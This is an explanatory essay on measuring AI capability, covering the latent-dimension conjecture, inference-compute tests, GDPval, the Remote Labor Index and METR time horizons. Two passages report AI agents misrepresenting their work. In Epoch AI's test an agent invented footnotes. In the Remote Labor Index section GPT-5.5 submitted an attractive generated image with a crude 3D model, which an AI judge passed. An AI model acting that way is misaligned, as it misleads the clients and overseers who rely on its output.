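Whether an agent should gather more information or think harder may depend on the domain's *latent dimension*, the number of underlying factors that determine its answers. Cunningham distinguishes this from surface dimension, the number of letters it takes to write a question down. A year of hourly tide heights has 8,760 entries, but a few dozen regular cycles predict them well. In a telephone directory of similar length, nobody can work out one person's number from everyone else's.

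In February 2026 Cunningham conjectured that nothing can substitute for collecting data in an intrinsically high-dimensional world, while low-dimensional structure brings "high returns to just thinking harder". He was responding to the common claim that a shortage of experiments will hold back AI research, since an automated biologist still needs a laboratory. He added that many domains that once looked high-dimensional have turned out not to be.

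Cunningham's *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* (2025), an earlier draft, gives examples of how much intelligence helps in different domains. People discover new species and planets by looking, and intelligence can't replace the observations. Protein folding has structure that runs through the whole domain, so a better reasoner can learn more from the same data. Domains like Carnehl and Schneider's line of questions, where only the nearest known answers help, fall between these extremes. Cunningham expected intelligence to add little there too, because the best prediction is a simple calculation.

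A harder version of the parity puzzle shows how the conjecture could work. Each question lists 100 random bits, and the answer is the parity of three of them, but nobody knows which three. There are 161,700 possible triples, and each past case rules out about half of the remaining wrong ones. After 10 cases, about 158 wrong triples still fit, and more thinking cannot distinguish them from the right one. After 25 cases, the right triple is almost always the only one left, so more data adds very little. But an agent with time to test only 1,000 triples has less than a 1 per cent chance of finding it. If every list of 100 bits had its own random answer, thinking would never help.

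Low latent dimension makes thinking valuable only when the structure is also hard to find. In the vector model, house prices depended on only three factors, and three well-chosen sales were enough to determine them with trivial arithmetic. Even when the structure is hard to find, thinking may need a lot of data. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had already determined. The conjecture is also hard to use as a forecast, because people often learn a domain's latent dimension only by discovering its structure.

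### More computation at the time of answering

Developers can let a trained model reason for longer by allowing it more tokens per task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect on six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026. It used five benchmarks and added earlier results from two cybersecurity tests.

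Each model made ten separate runs on every task in the five benchmarks. In only half of the runs, the model was told whether each answer it submitted was right (or, on HealthBench, the answer's score). A model could submit up to 999 answers in a run and received credit for its best one. When the record of a run grew too long, a summary written by the model replaced the older parts.

The table compares scores at the upper end of the usual published budget with scores at the new limit, averaged over the models and both kinds of run:

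| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | New limit, tokens | Increase in budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4 times | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 1.9 times | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 10 times | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 78 times | 11.9 |
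| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 625 times | 0.3 |

The small gain on TerminalBench is partly due to the small increase in budget, and all six models were still improving at the limit. The FrontierMath result is based on only twelve problems.

Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench offer the clearest evidence on processing, because the models had no tools and couldn't look anything up. On the exam, a bigger budget added 8.3 points without feedback, though some of that may be luck, since a model could submit many guesses. With feedback, the gain was 15.5 points, but telling a model that its answer is wrong also gives it new information.

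HealthBench's flat score might mean that its questions depend on knowledge that a model either has or lacks. McFadyen and colleagues mention this possibility, but also suspect the automated marking and their own setup. Without feedback, every HealthBench run ended before exhausting its budget because the model kept repeating essentially the same answer. The result therefore shows that these models made little use of permission to think longer, but it doesn't show that longer thought can't help.

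Extra tokens can be spent on one long chain of reasoning or several shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run with ten runs on the same total budget, counting the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. The ten did better on average on every benchmark, by 28 points on HealthBench and 19 on Humanity's Last Exam, but by only 3 on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. Someone who can't recognise the best of ten answers would gain less. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did better with one long run. This fits the idea that newer models can sustain a longer chain, although twelve problems are too few to establish it.

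Newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and succeeding more consistently, and less by using fewer tokens on tasks they could already do. A test with one small token budget can therefore understate progress.

### Telling width from depth

Outside artificial puzzles, researchers have no direct count of reasoning steps, and tokens are a poor substitute. The token totals in these experiments include text that the models read as well as text they wrote, and on the coding and mathematics benchmarks some of it came from tools. A larger token budget on those benchmarks could therefore give a model more information as well as more processing.

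Memory can also replace reasoning. An agent that has memorised the parity of all eight combinations of three bits can look up the answer instead of calculating it. The table doubles with each extra bit and passes a billion entries at 30 bits, but in a familiar domain memory can still replace much of the reasoning. Knowledge also affects how much an agent can work out in a single step. An experienced chess player can see at a glance a threat that a beginner has to work out move by move.

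An AI can also use reasoning to get information. With web access, it can decide what to look for, read what it finds and search again, so how much it learns depends partly on how well it reasons. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, good reasoning helps a model choose actions that reveal the rules. Cunningham recommends testing AI on problems that mix data and logic in this way, such as complex video games, because a capable model can match many other problems to a textbook method. These problems may be better tests of overall ability, but a failure could come from too little information, too little processing or both.

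An evaluator could separate the two somewhat by turning off search, then giving a model either half or all of the relevant documents and either a small or a large token budget. Write $s_{ij}$ for the score, where $i$ is 1 with all the documents and $j$ is 1 with the large budget. The extra gain from having both is

$$I=s_{11}-s_{10}-s_{01}+s_{00}$$

This is 50 points in the three-bit puzzle, and it would be zero if each added the same amount with or without the other. But the documents add to a model's information only if the model did not already know their contents.

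## Estimates of the share of tasks from ratings and tests

A task model needs a value for the share of tasks that AI can perform. Researchers have estimated this share in two ways. Some ask raters to judge from a written description whether AI could do a piece of work or speed it up. Others give the work to an AI and have experts grade the result.

### Ratings of jobs and tasks

The most famous early estimate is from Frey and Osborne, who in 2013 put 47 per cent of American employment at high risk of automation. With the help of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not, then trained a classifier to extend the labels to 702. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn later used individual workers' reports of what they did, and estimated 9 per cent. Their figure was lower because people with the same job title do different things, and most of them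 have some tasks that are hard to automate.

Other researchers built indices of how exposed occupations are to AI. Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans matched uses of AI, such as image recognition, with the human abilities each occupation requires according to O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Michael Webb looked for overlap between the text of patents and descriptions of workers' tasks. Either method can show that one occupation is more exposed than another, but neither gives a share of tasks.

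In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) asked raters whether a language model would at least halve the time a person needs for a task, at the same quality. Quality counted as the same if whoever received the work wouldn't notice or care that a model had helped. Raters could answer no, yes with a chatbot alone, or yes but only with extra software built on the model. These answers can be added up to give a share of tasks.

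The researchers themselves labelled the clearly physical activities. Contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI labelled the others, and an early version of GPT-4 rated all the tasks separately. The share depends heavily on which answers count:

| What counts as exposed | Share of tasks, human raters | Share of tasks, GPT-4 | Occupations at least half exposed, human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
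| Chatbot alone is enough | 15% | 14% | 2.3% |
| As above, plus half a task for each that needs extra software | 31% | 35% | 21.6% |
| As above, but a full task for each that needs extra software | 47% | 56% | 47.3% |

Every row uses the same labels from human raters. The broadest definition gives three times the share of tasks that the narrowest does, but twenty times the share of half-exposed occupations. The middle row, which the paper uses for most of its analysis, depends on a weight of one half that represents the extra investment firms would need to make.

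The human ratings and GPT-4's ratings of whether a chatbot alone would be enough matched for 81 per cent of tasks. Each set had a yes for about 15 per cent of tasks, so they would have matched for 75 per cent if the yeses had been assigned at random, and the correlation between them was only 0.22. Under the broadest definition, the ratings matched for 82 per cent of tasks, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance, and the correlation was 0.65. The ratings were therefore fairly consistent about what future software might do, but much less consistent about which tasks a chatbot could already speed up.

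Eloundou and colleagues also report that human raters mostly didn't know which occupation an activity belonged to. A casino cashier does the activity "Execute sales or other financial transactions" in person, for example, while an online merchant does it at a computer. The researchers concluded that good labels need people who do the job or know it well. A later MIT study of workers took this approach.

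Ratings also go out of date. These raters had the GPT-3.5 models of early 2023 in mind, and occupations that rely on science and critical thinking scored lower on exposure. Three years later, AI was proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Acemoglu's ten-year forecast takes its exposed share from this study.

### Comparing AI's work with an expert's

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, tested models directly on work tasks. The team took the nine sectors that each produce more than 5 per cent of American GDP. In each sector, they chose about five occupations with the largest total pay among those that are mostly digital. They counted an occupation as mostly digital if GPT-4o classified at least 60 per cent of its tasks as digital, so even this test relies partly on ratings. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn a total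 of about \$3 trillion a year.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. For a public set of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation read the request and ranked two or more unlabelled products. Each comparison took over an hour.

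The best model in the first round, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. By April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5*, GPT-5.5 did so in 84.9 per cent, Claude Opus 4.7 in 80.3 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 67.3 per cent.

OpenAI's later launches do not give a win rate against people. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports Elo ratings, like those in chess, from GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval run by the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol was 254 points ahead of GPT-5.5, which on the usual Elo scale means it would win about 81 per cent of contests between them. On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*, the top three models are within ten points of one another, so any two of them would be almost evenly matched. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, does not include GDPval in its tables.

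A model can win a comparison on presentation as well as content. In the original study, a general instruction to check layout and correctness raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 percentage points. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory on real-world knowledge* (2025) reports that Opus 4.1 lagged far behind people on plain text, but PDFs, spreadsheets and other formatted files made up more than 80 per cent of the products. Clients care how a report looks, so this isn't simply a flaw. Pairs of experts also gave the same verdict only 71 per cent of the time. When other experts reviewed products that had lost for GPT-5, they put the model's version ahead in 23 per cent of their ratings.

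GDPval's prompts also contain information that a worker would normally have to find. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42 per cent of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. The test excludes work that depends on talking to colleagues, on a firm's own software or on a lot of unwritten knowledge.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026) noted that GPT-5.2 had reached parity with experts on GDPval while AI's economic effects remained muted. The article describes a test of AI agents on three tasks from the writer's own work. One was to move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, a tedious job that takes him about two hours. The better of two agents copied the main text to one site but invented the footnotes. Agents have since become much better at using software, but the GDPval score at the time did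 not indicate this kind of failure.

### Why a win rate is not a share of work

GDPval includes a calculation of how much time a model saves. Suppose an expert tries the model once, checks the result, and does the task from scratch if it isn't good enough. If $M$ is the model's time, $R$ the time to check, $H$ the time the expert would need alone and $w$ the model's win rate, the expected time is

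$$T=M+R+(1-w)H$$

On average, the expert took 404 minutes to do a task ($H$) and 109 minutes to check the model's work ($R$). GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39 per cent, so an expert using it would need about 360 minutes ($T$). The model alone was 90 times as fast as the expert, but using it made the expert only 1.12 times as fast. With GPT-5.5's win rate of 84.9 per cent and the same times, the expert would be 2.3 times as fast. Even a model that always won would make the expert only 3.6 times as fast if checking still took 109 minutes.

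The same win rate can also describe very different abilities. One model might always succeed at 85 per cent of tasks and always fail at the rest, while another might succeed at every task 85 per cent of the time. A firm that knew which tasks the first model could do would hand those over without checking and work about 6 times as fast. With the second model, the firm would have to check everything, so it would still work only 2.3 times as fast. The first model has a task share of 85 per cent in the sense that task models require. The second arguably has a share of zero, because it can't be trusted to do any task unchecked.

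Another limitation is that the 220 public tasks involve only 208 of the 1,470 tasks that O\*NET lists for these occupations, or 14 per cent. Even if GPT-5.5 could fully perform 84.9 per cent of those 208, it could perform anywhere from 12 to 98 per cent of all 1,470, depending on how many of the untested tasks it could do. The 44 occupations also exclude most physical work.

### Complete freelance projects

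*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects, most of which clients had already paid for. The researchers bought past projects from freelancers on Upwork and added some from elsewhere. Each project comes with the original brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The projects include 3D models, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost \$200.

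In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, human evaluators compare the AI's work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent's rate was 2.5 per cent. The most common reasons for failure were poor quality, in 45.6 per cent of cases, and incomplete work, in 35.7 per cent.

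Scale Labs also reports that evaluators agreed 94.4 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence of reliability because almost all the projects failed, and two people who each accepted 2.5 per cent of projects at random would agree 95 per cent of the time. The evaluators agreed that most of the work was unacceptable, but the figure does not show whether they would pick the same successes.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports newer scores of 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) dates the increase to July 2026 and gives the top score as 16.1 per cent. The rise reflects changes to the test as well as better models. The spending limit per project rose from \$30 at launch to \$50, or \$150 for the more expensive Fable 5, and agents had more than 30 professional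 applications and a second agent to criticise their work.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge, which it tuned on older models and then applied to newer ones. The judge passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as people did, and 18.8 per cent of Opus 4.8's, more than twice as many. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator and a crude 3D model, whose flaws a judge could see only by opening the file. The AI judge still ranked the AI models well, which is some reassurance about GDPval-AA, since systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* describes its grading as automatic too. But a judge that ranks models correctly can still be badly wrong about how much work they can do.

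### The same model at 85 and 6 per cent

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 84.9 per cent of GDPval comparisons but on 6.3 per cent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The freelance projects take people longer than the GDPval tasks, but this explains little of the gap, because models' success on the index did not fall as human completion time rose.

The type of work probably matters most. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes the Remote Labor Index as a test of multimedia projects. Many of these projects require an agent to use specialist software and judge the result by eye or ear. Early successes on the index included report writing and data retrieval, which are similar to GDPval's tasks.

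The grading also differs. A GDPval expert chooses between the model's work and a human's, so the model can win with an imperfect product if the human's seems worse. On the Remote Labor Index, a client may reject the whole project because of a missing file or a building that changes shape between views.

Neither test samples all digital work. The freelance projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that involves dealing with clients, which probably makes the test easier for AI. They also excluded back-end software development because evaluators couldn't easily inspect it on their platform. This exclusion probably makes the test harder, since AI is good at programming. If half of all digital work resembled GDPval and half resembled the freelance projects, GPT-5.5's success rate would be about 46 per cent. Nobody knows the real proportions, so the figure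 could be almost anywhere between 6 and 85 per cent.

The best current models would probably score higher on freelance projects than models did in July. On AutomationBench, another test of professional work, OpenAI reports 18.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 41.4 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, which came out two months later.

### What is worth automating

A firm that could automate a task may still find it cheaper to pay a person. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often this happens in computer vision, where researchers have good data on the cost of making a model more accurate. That cost rises steeply as accuracy approaches 100 per cent, so a firm may do best by automating part of a task and leaving the hard cases to people.

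Suppose a firm pays \$50,000 a year for people to inspect parcels for damage, and can choose among three systems:

| Share of the work automated | Yearly cost of the system | Net saving, one firm | Net saving per firm, ten firms sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | \$20,000 | \$10,000 | \$28,000 |
| 90% | \$40,000 | \$5,000 | \$41,000 |
| 100% | \$120,000 | −\$70,000 | \$38,000 |

A firm acting alone should automate 60 per cent of the work. If ten firms share the cost, each should automate 90 per cent. Full automation is technically possible in both cases but is not the best choice in either. It would be the best choice if a hundred firms shared the cost.

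Li and colleagues made this kind of comparison for 420 visual tasks in 263 American occupations. They surveyed 3,778 workers and other experts, partly to learn how accurately each task must be done. To convert a model's accuracy into working time, they measured how much uncertainty is left for a person to resolve. For example, an inspector who must choose among eight equally likely categories faces 3 bits of uncertainty. If a model narrows the choice to two, 1 bit remains, so by this measure the inspector needs roughly a third of the time. That estimate may be too low if the inspector still has to examine the whole image.

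They found that firms acting alone could profitably automate work that accounts for about 11 per cent of the pay for tasks exposed to computer vision, mostly through partial automation. This share would rise sharply if all firms that need the same task done used a common system. The 11 per cent is about half the 23 per cent in Acemoglu's forecast, which came from an earlier study by some of the same researchers. The two studies model automation differently, so the lower figure doesn't mean that automation has become less worthwhile.

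Neither result transfers directly to language models. Millions of customers share the cost of developing a general-purpose model, which is closer to the economy-wide case. But Li and colleagues point out that many tasks still require a firm to pay for extra accuracy. Sharing the development cost also doesn't reduce the cost of checking the model's work. In GDPval, an expert's work cost \$361 a task and GPT-5's cost less than a dollar, but checking GPT-5's work cost \$86. Once the expert had also redone the failures, the saving was only about 15 per cent.

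## Timed experiments on the length of tasks AI can complete

A success rate such as 85 or 6 per cent means little unless readers know how hard the tasks were, and a fixed test stops being useful once models pass nearly all of it. METR's researchers wanted a scale that could measure both the weak models of 2019 and much stronger ones, so they measured a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people on a set of tasks, ran AI models on the same set, and estimated the length of task that each model could complete with a 50 per cent success rate.

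### From human times to a success curve

The 170 tasks came mainly from three sets:

| Set | Number of tasks | Time a person needs | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps in a programmer's work |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Varied software tasks |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Research engineering in machine learning |

In a three-second task, the model must pick out the shell script from four file names. In a nine-minute task, it must fix an error in the input files of a molecular simulation. In an eight-hour task, it must speed up a program that tests trading strategies, with the goal of making it 30 times faster.

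METR hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They made over 800 attempts at the tasks, totaling 2,529 hours. According to emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, METR paid them extra for speed or success, and an attempt failed if the person gave up, submitted a wrong answer or reached eight hours. The researchers had no human times for 21 tasks, so they estimated how long those would take a person.

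The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If two people succeed, one in one hour and the other in four, the geometric mean is $\sqrt{1\times4}=2$ hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. One very slow person raises the geometric mean less than the ordinary average.

Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times. A program scored the results, and the researchers converted any graded score into success or failure, using a threshold meant to represent human performance. They also reduced the influence of groups of similar tasks, so that a family of nine counted as much as three unrelated tasks. Finally, they fitted a success curve for each model:

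$$\Pr(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task, and $h$ is the 50 per cent horizon, since the formula gives a success rate of one half when $t=h$. The number $\beta$ describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent horizon is the length at which $(t/h)^\beta=\tfrac14$, which is $h\times4^{-1/\beta}$.

When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, METR put its horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50 per cent success and 25 minutes for 80 per cent, as tdo (2025) noted in a forum thread, *tdko's Shortform*. These two figures determine the whole curve. They imply $\beta=\ln 4/\ln(137/25)\approx0.81$, which gives:

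| Length of task | Predicted success of GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 12.5 hours | 20% |

Under the formula, the ratio of the 20 per cent horizon to $h$ always equals the ratio of $h$ to the 80 per cent horizon. Thomas Kwa, in a later list of the measure's limitations for METR, notes that a model's estimated 80 per cent horizon can therefore fall when the model gets better at tasks near its 20 per cent horizon, because the fitted curve flattens. This can happen even though the model has got no worse at anything.

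### From seven months to about four

The 50 per cent horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons and found that they doubled every 207 days, with a 95 per cent interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at nearly the same rate. The models improved partly because they learned to recover from mistakes. In failed runs, a 2023 version of GPT-4 often kept repeating an action that hadn't worked. OpenAI's later o1 rarely did, although half of its failures came from giving up too early.

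The researchers trusted this trend more than any one model's horizon, because many errors affect all the models alike. If the one-hour tasks are easy for AI, every horizon is too long, but the rate of growth hardly changes. Even if every horizon were ten times too long, the trend would reach a given length only 3.3 doublings later, or just under two years.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. Old models came out worse and most recent ones better:

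| Model | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 | 95% interval, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 hours | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |

Opus 4.5's horizon was 54 times GPT-4's on the original tasks and 91 times on the new set. Switching to the new set shortened the estimated doubling time from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which would explain some of the change. But even on the original tasks, the recent doubling time was already shorter than seven months.

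*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the update, puts growth in time horizons at about 10 times a year, up from about 3 times before 2024. It attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning, in which developers train models by rewarding success, and predicts slower growth once that training takes up a sizeable part of computing budgets. Kwa sees a good argument that growth will eventually accelerate instead, because an AI that could do everything would have an infinite horizon. Forecasts are very sensitive to whether growth is assumed to slow down or speed up. In one model of AI timelines, changing how far growth departs from a steady exponential moves the predicted date of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

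By early 2026, models were becoming too capable for even the larger set of tasks. On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting the curves. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the correction lowered the estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 14.5 hours to about 12. The lower figure still surprised Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 was estimated at half that, though its 95 per cent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

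Kwa and colleagues projected that AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon would reach that length in spring 2028 if it doubled every 207 days, in mid-2027 if it doubled every 131 days, and in January 2027 if it doubled every 89 days.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the expanded task set as nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart of successive models, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. That is the last model on the chart. METR listed no horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, and other models have since overtaken both.

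Researchers have responded by building longer tasks. In April, METR reported early results from MirrorCode, a set of coding tasks that take people weeks. AI agents rebuilt a 16,000-line program in these tests. A time horizon of weeks would require a 50 per cent success rate across a varied set of tasks of that length, so completing some of them isn't enough.

The newest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November. METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the earlier ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, mainly where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises press coverage of the update.

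### What a horizon does not measure

A two-hour horizon describes the human labour that the AI replaces, not how long the AI works. METR says that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and need to look up less.

The time horizon doesn't measure the share of jobs AI can do, although people often read the chart that way. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share the chart often imply that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers. Kwa argues that a firm can't hand over every task shorter than the horizon, because some work is worth automating only at 98 per cent reliability or better. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of automation. Even if the AI needs help half as often, it will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take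 a person longer to fix.

METR can't reliably estimate a 99 per cent horizon. Kwa thinks that would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1 per cent of them. If 2 per cent of the tasks were broken, no model could pass more than 98 per cent, and every model's 99 per cent horizon would appear to be zero.

The 50 per cent success rate also averages over very different tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time horizon doesn't show which tasks a model will reliably complete and which it won't.

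METR counts a piece of work as one task only if it is coherent and cannot trivially be split into independent parts. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems would take one person a thousand hours, but a thousand people or a thousand copies of an AI could finish them in an hour, so METR counts them as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Debugging a complex system is harder to split, because each repair may expose a fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried.

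The distinction affects how reliable an AI must be. An AI that solves 99.9 per cent of one-hour problems will solve about 999 out of a thousand. If instead each hour of work depended on the one before and no error could be repaired, it would finish the whole thousand-hour chain only 37 per cent of the time. A long horizon is therefore closer to being able to complete a long chain of dependent steps than to being able to do a large volume of work. Real projects often combine dependent and separate work. Several programmers could divide up much of a 16,000-line program, so it is debatable how many of its hours belong to a single task.

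Very long horizons are also ambiguous because a person on a three-year project gets instructions and criticism from a manager along the way, while METR's earlier tasks involved no conversation with anyone. Kwa concludes that those tasks don't determine whether an AI with a three-year horizon could manage without that feedback.

### Whose time, and which attempts

The people METR timed were new to each task. To see how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues compared how long different people took to fix a few real issues in METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. AI models did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times did. If the same ratio held elsewhere, GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes would correspond to 8 to 27 minutes of work by someone who knows the code.

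METR replies that its times are for newcomers, which makes them useful to a firm choosing between an AI and a freelancer. A firm that wants to take work off its experienced staff should expect a much shorter horizon.

Leaving out failed attempts biases the times in the opposite direction. On the two sets of longer tasks, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts. Suppose three people try a task, and one finishes in 2 hours, one finishes in 4, and one gives up after 8. METR's method takes the geometric mean of the two successful times, $\sqrt{2\times4}$, or 2.8 hours. If the third person would have succeeded after 16 hours, the geometric mean for all three would be 5.0 hours. The method makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, so its estimates of AI's time horizons are too short.

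Kwa accepts that counting failures would lengthen the measured times, but says METR left them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026) and found that including failures raises horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The increase in horizons is also small compared with the 5- to 18-fold difference between contractors’ and maintainers’ times.

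METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test for. If so, the hard tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, and time horizons would have grown faster than measured.

Human completion times are least reliable for the longest tasks. In Time Horizon 1.1, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have times measured from people, partly because attempts were limited to eight hours. METR estimated the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that people typically made about four attempts at each of the 228 tasks, and that 29 per cent of the tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. In the first experiment, the share was 12 per cent.

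Kwa argues that moderate timing errors can't change the slope of the long-run trend much, because the tasks vary in length by a factor of about 10,000. He also reports Cunningham's objection that if METR has consistently misjudged the length of the long tasks, it could be wrong about how much progress sped up in 2025. Kwa's argument works for the trend since 2019, but it is much weaker for the months in which models moved from two-hour tasks to twelve-hour ones, because all the evidence for that period comes from long tasks whose lengths were poorly measured.

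Having few long tasks also makes each horizon estimate imprecise. METR first published a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. It calculated the interval by repeatedly redrawing tasks at random from its own set. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

A rough calculation shows why such wide intervals are hard to avoid. If a model always succeeds at about half of 31 tasks and always fails at the rest, the estimate of its success rate on tasks of that length has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. With a curve as steep as GPT-5's, an error of 18 points changes the estimated horizon by a factor of 2.5. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because the models are tested on the same tasks, but Kwa still sees little point in asking whether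 a new model is 10 or 20 per cent ahead.

### Clean tests and messy work

A model may do well on a task because its training data contained the answer. The fixes to METR's own software provide a small check on this. They were not in any model's training data, and the models still did about as well on them as contractors' times predicted. This is evidence that leaked answers are not the main reason models do well, though it covers few tasks and only early models. METR also keeps some tasks private and runs them only where the provider agrees not to retain the data.

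Developers can use almost any task that a program can grade as a training exercise, and they train their models extensively on such exercises. So even if METR keeps its tasks secret, a model may have had far more practice at that type of work than at the rest of a programmer's job. Kwa says that avoiding the resulting overestimate of AI ability would mean building more realistic graded tasks than the AI companies do, which is hard.

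METR's original tasks are also tidier than most work. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer ones for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or changing surroundings. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves. METR later found that performance is substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it.

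The November update tested judgment more directly. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Rapid progress on checkable tasks therefore doesn't guarantee equally rapid progress on work such as choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define and slow to confirm.

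Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI performs far better on tests than in real work. He converted models' scores on an index of many benchmarks into METR horizons and compared these with company data on AI doing actual research. At an 80 per cent success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's.

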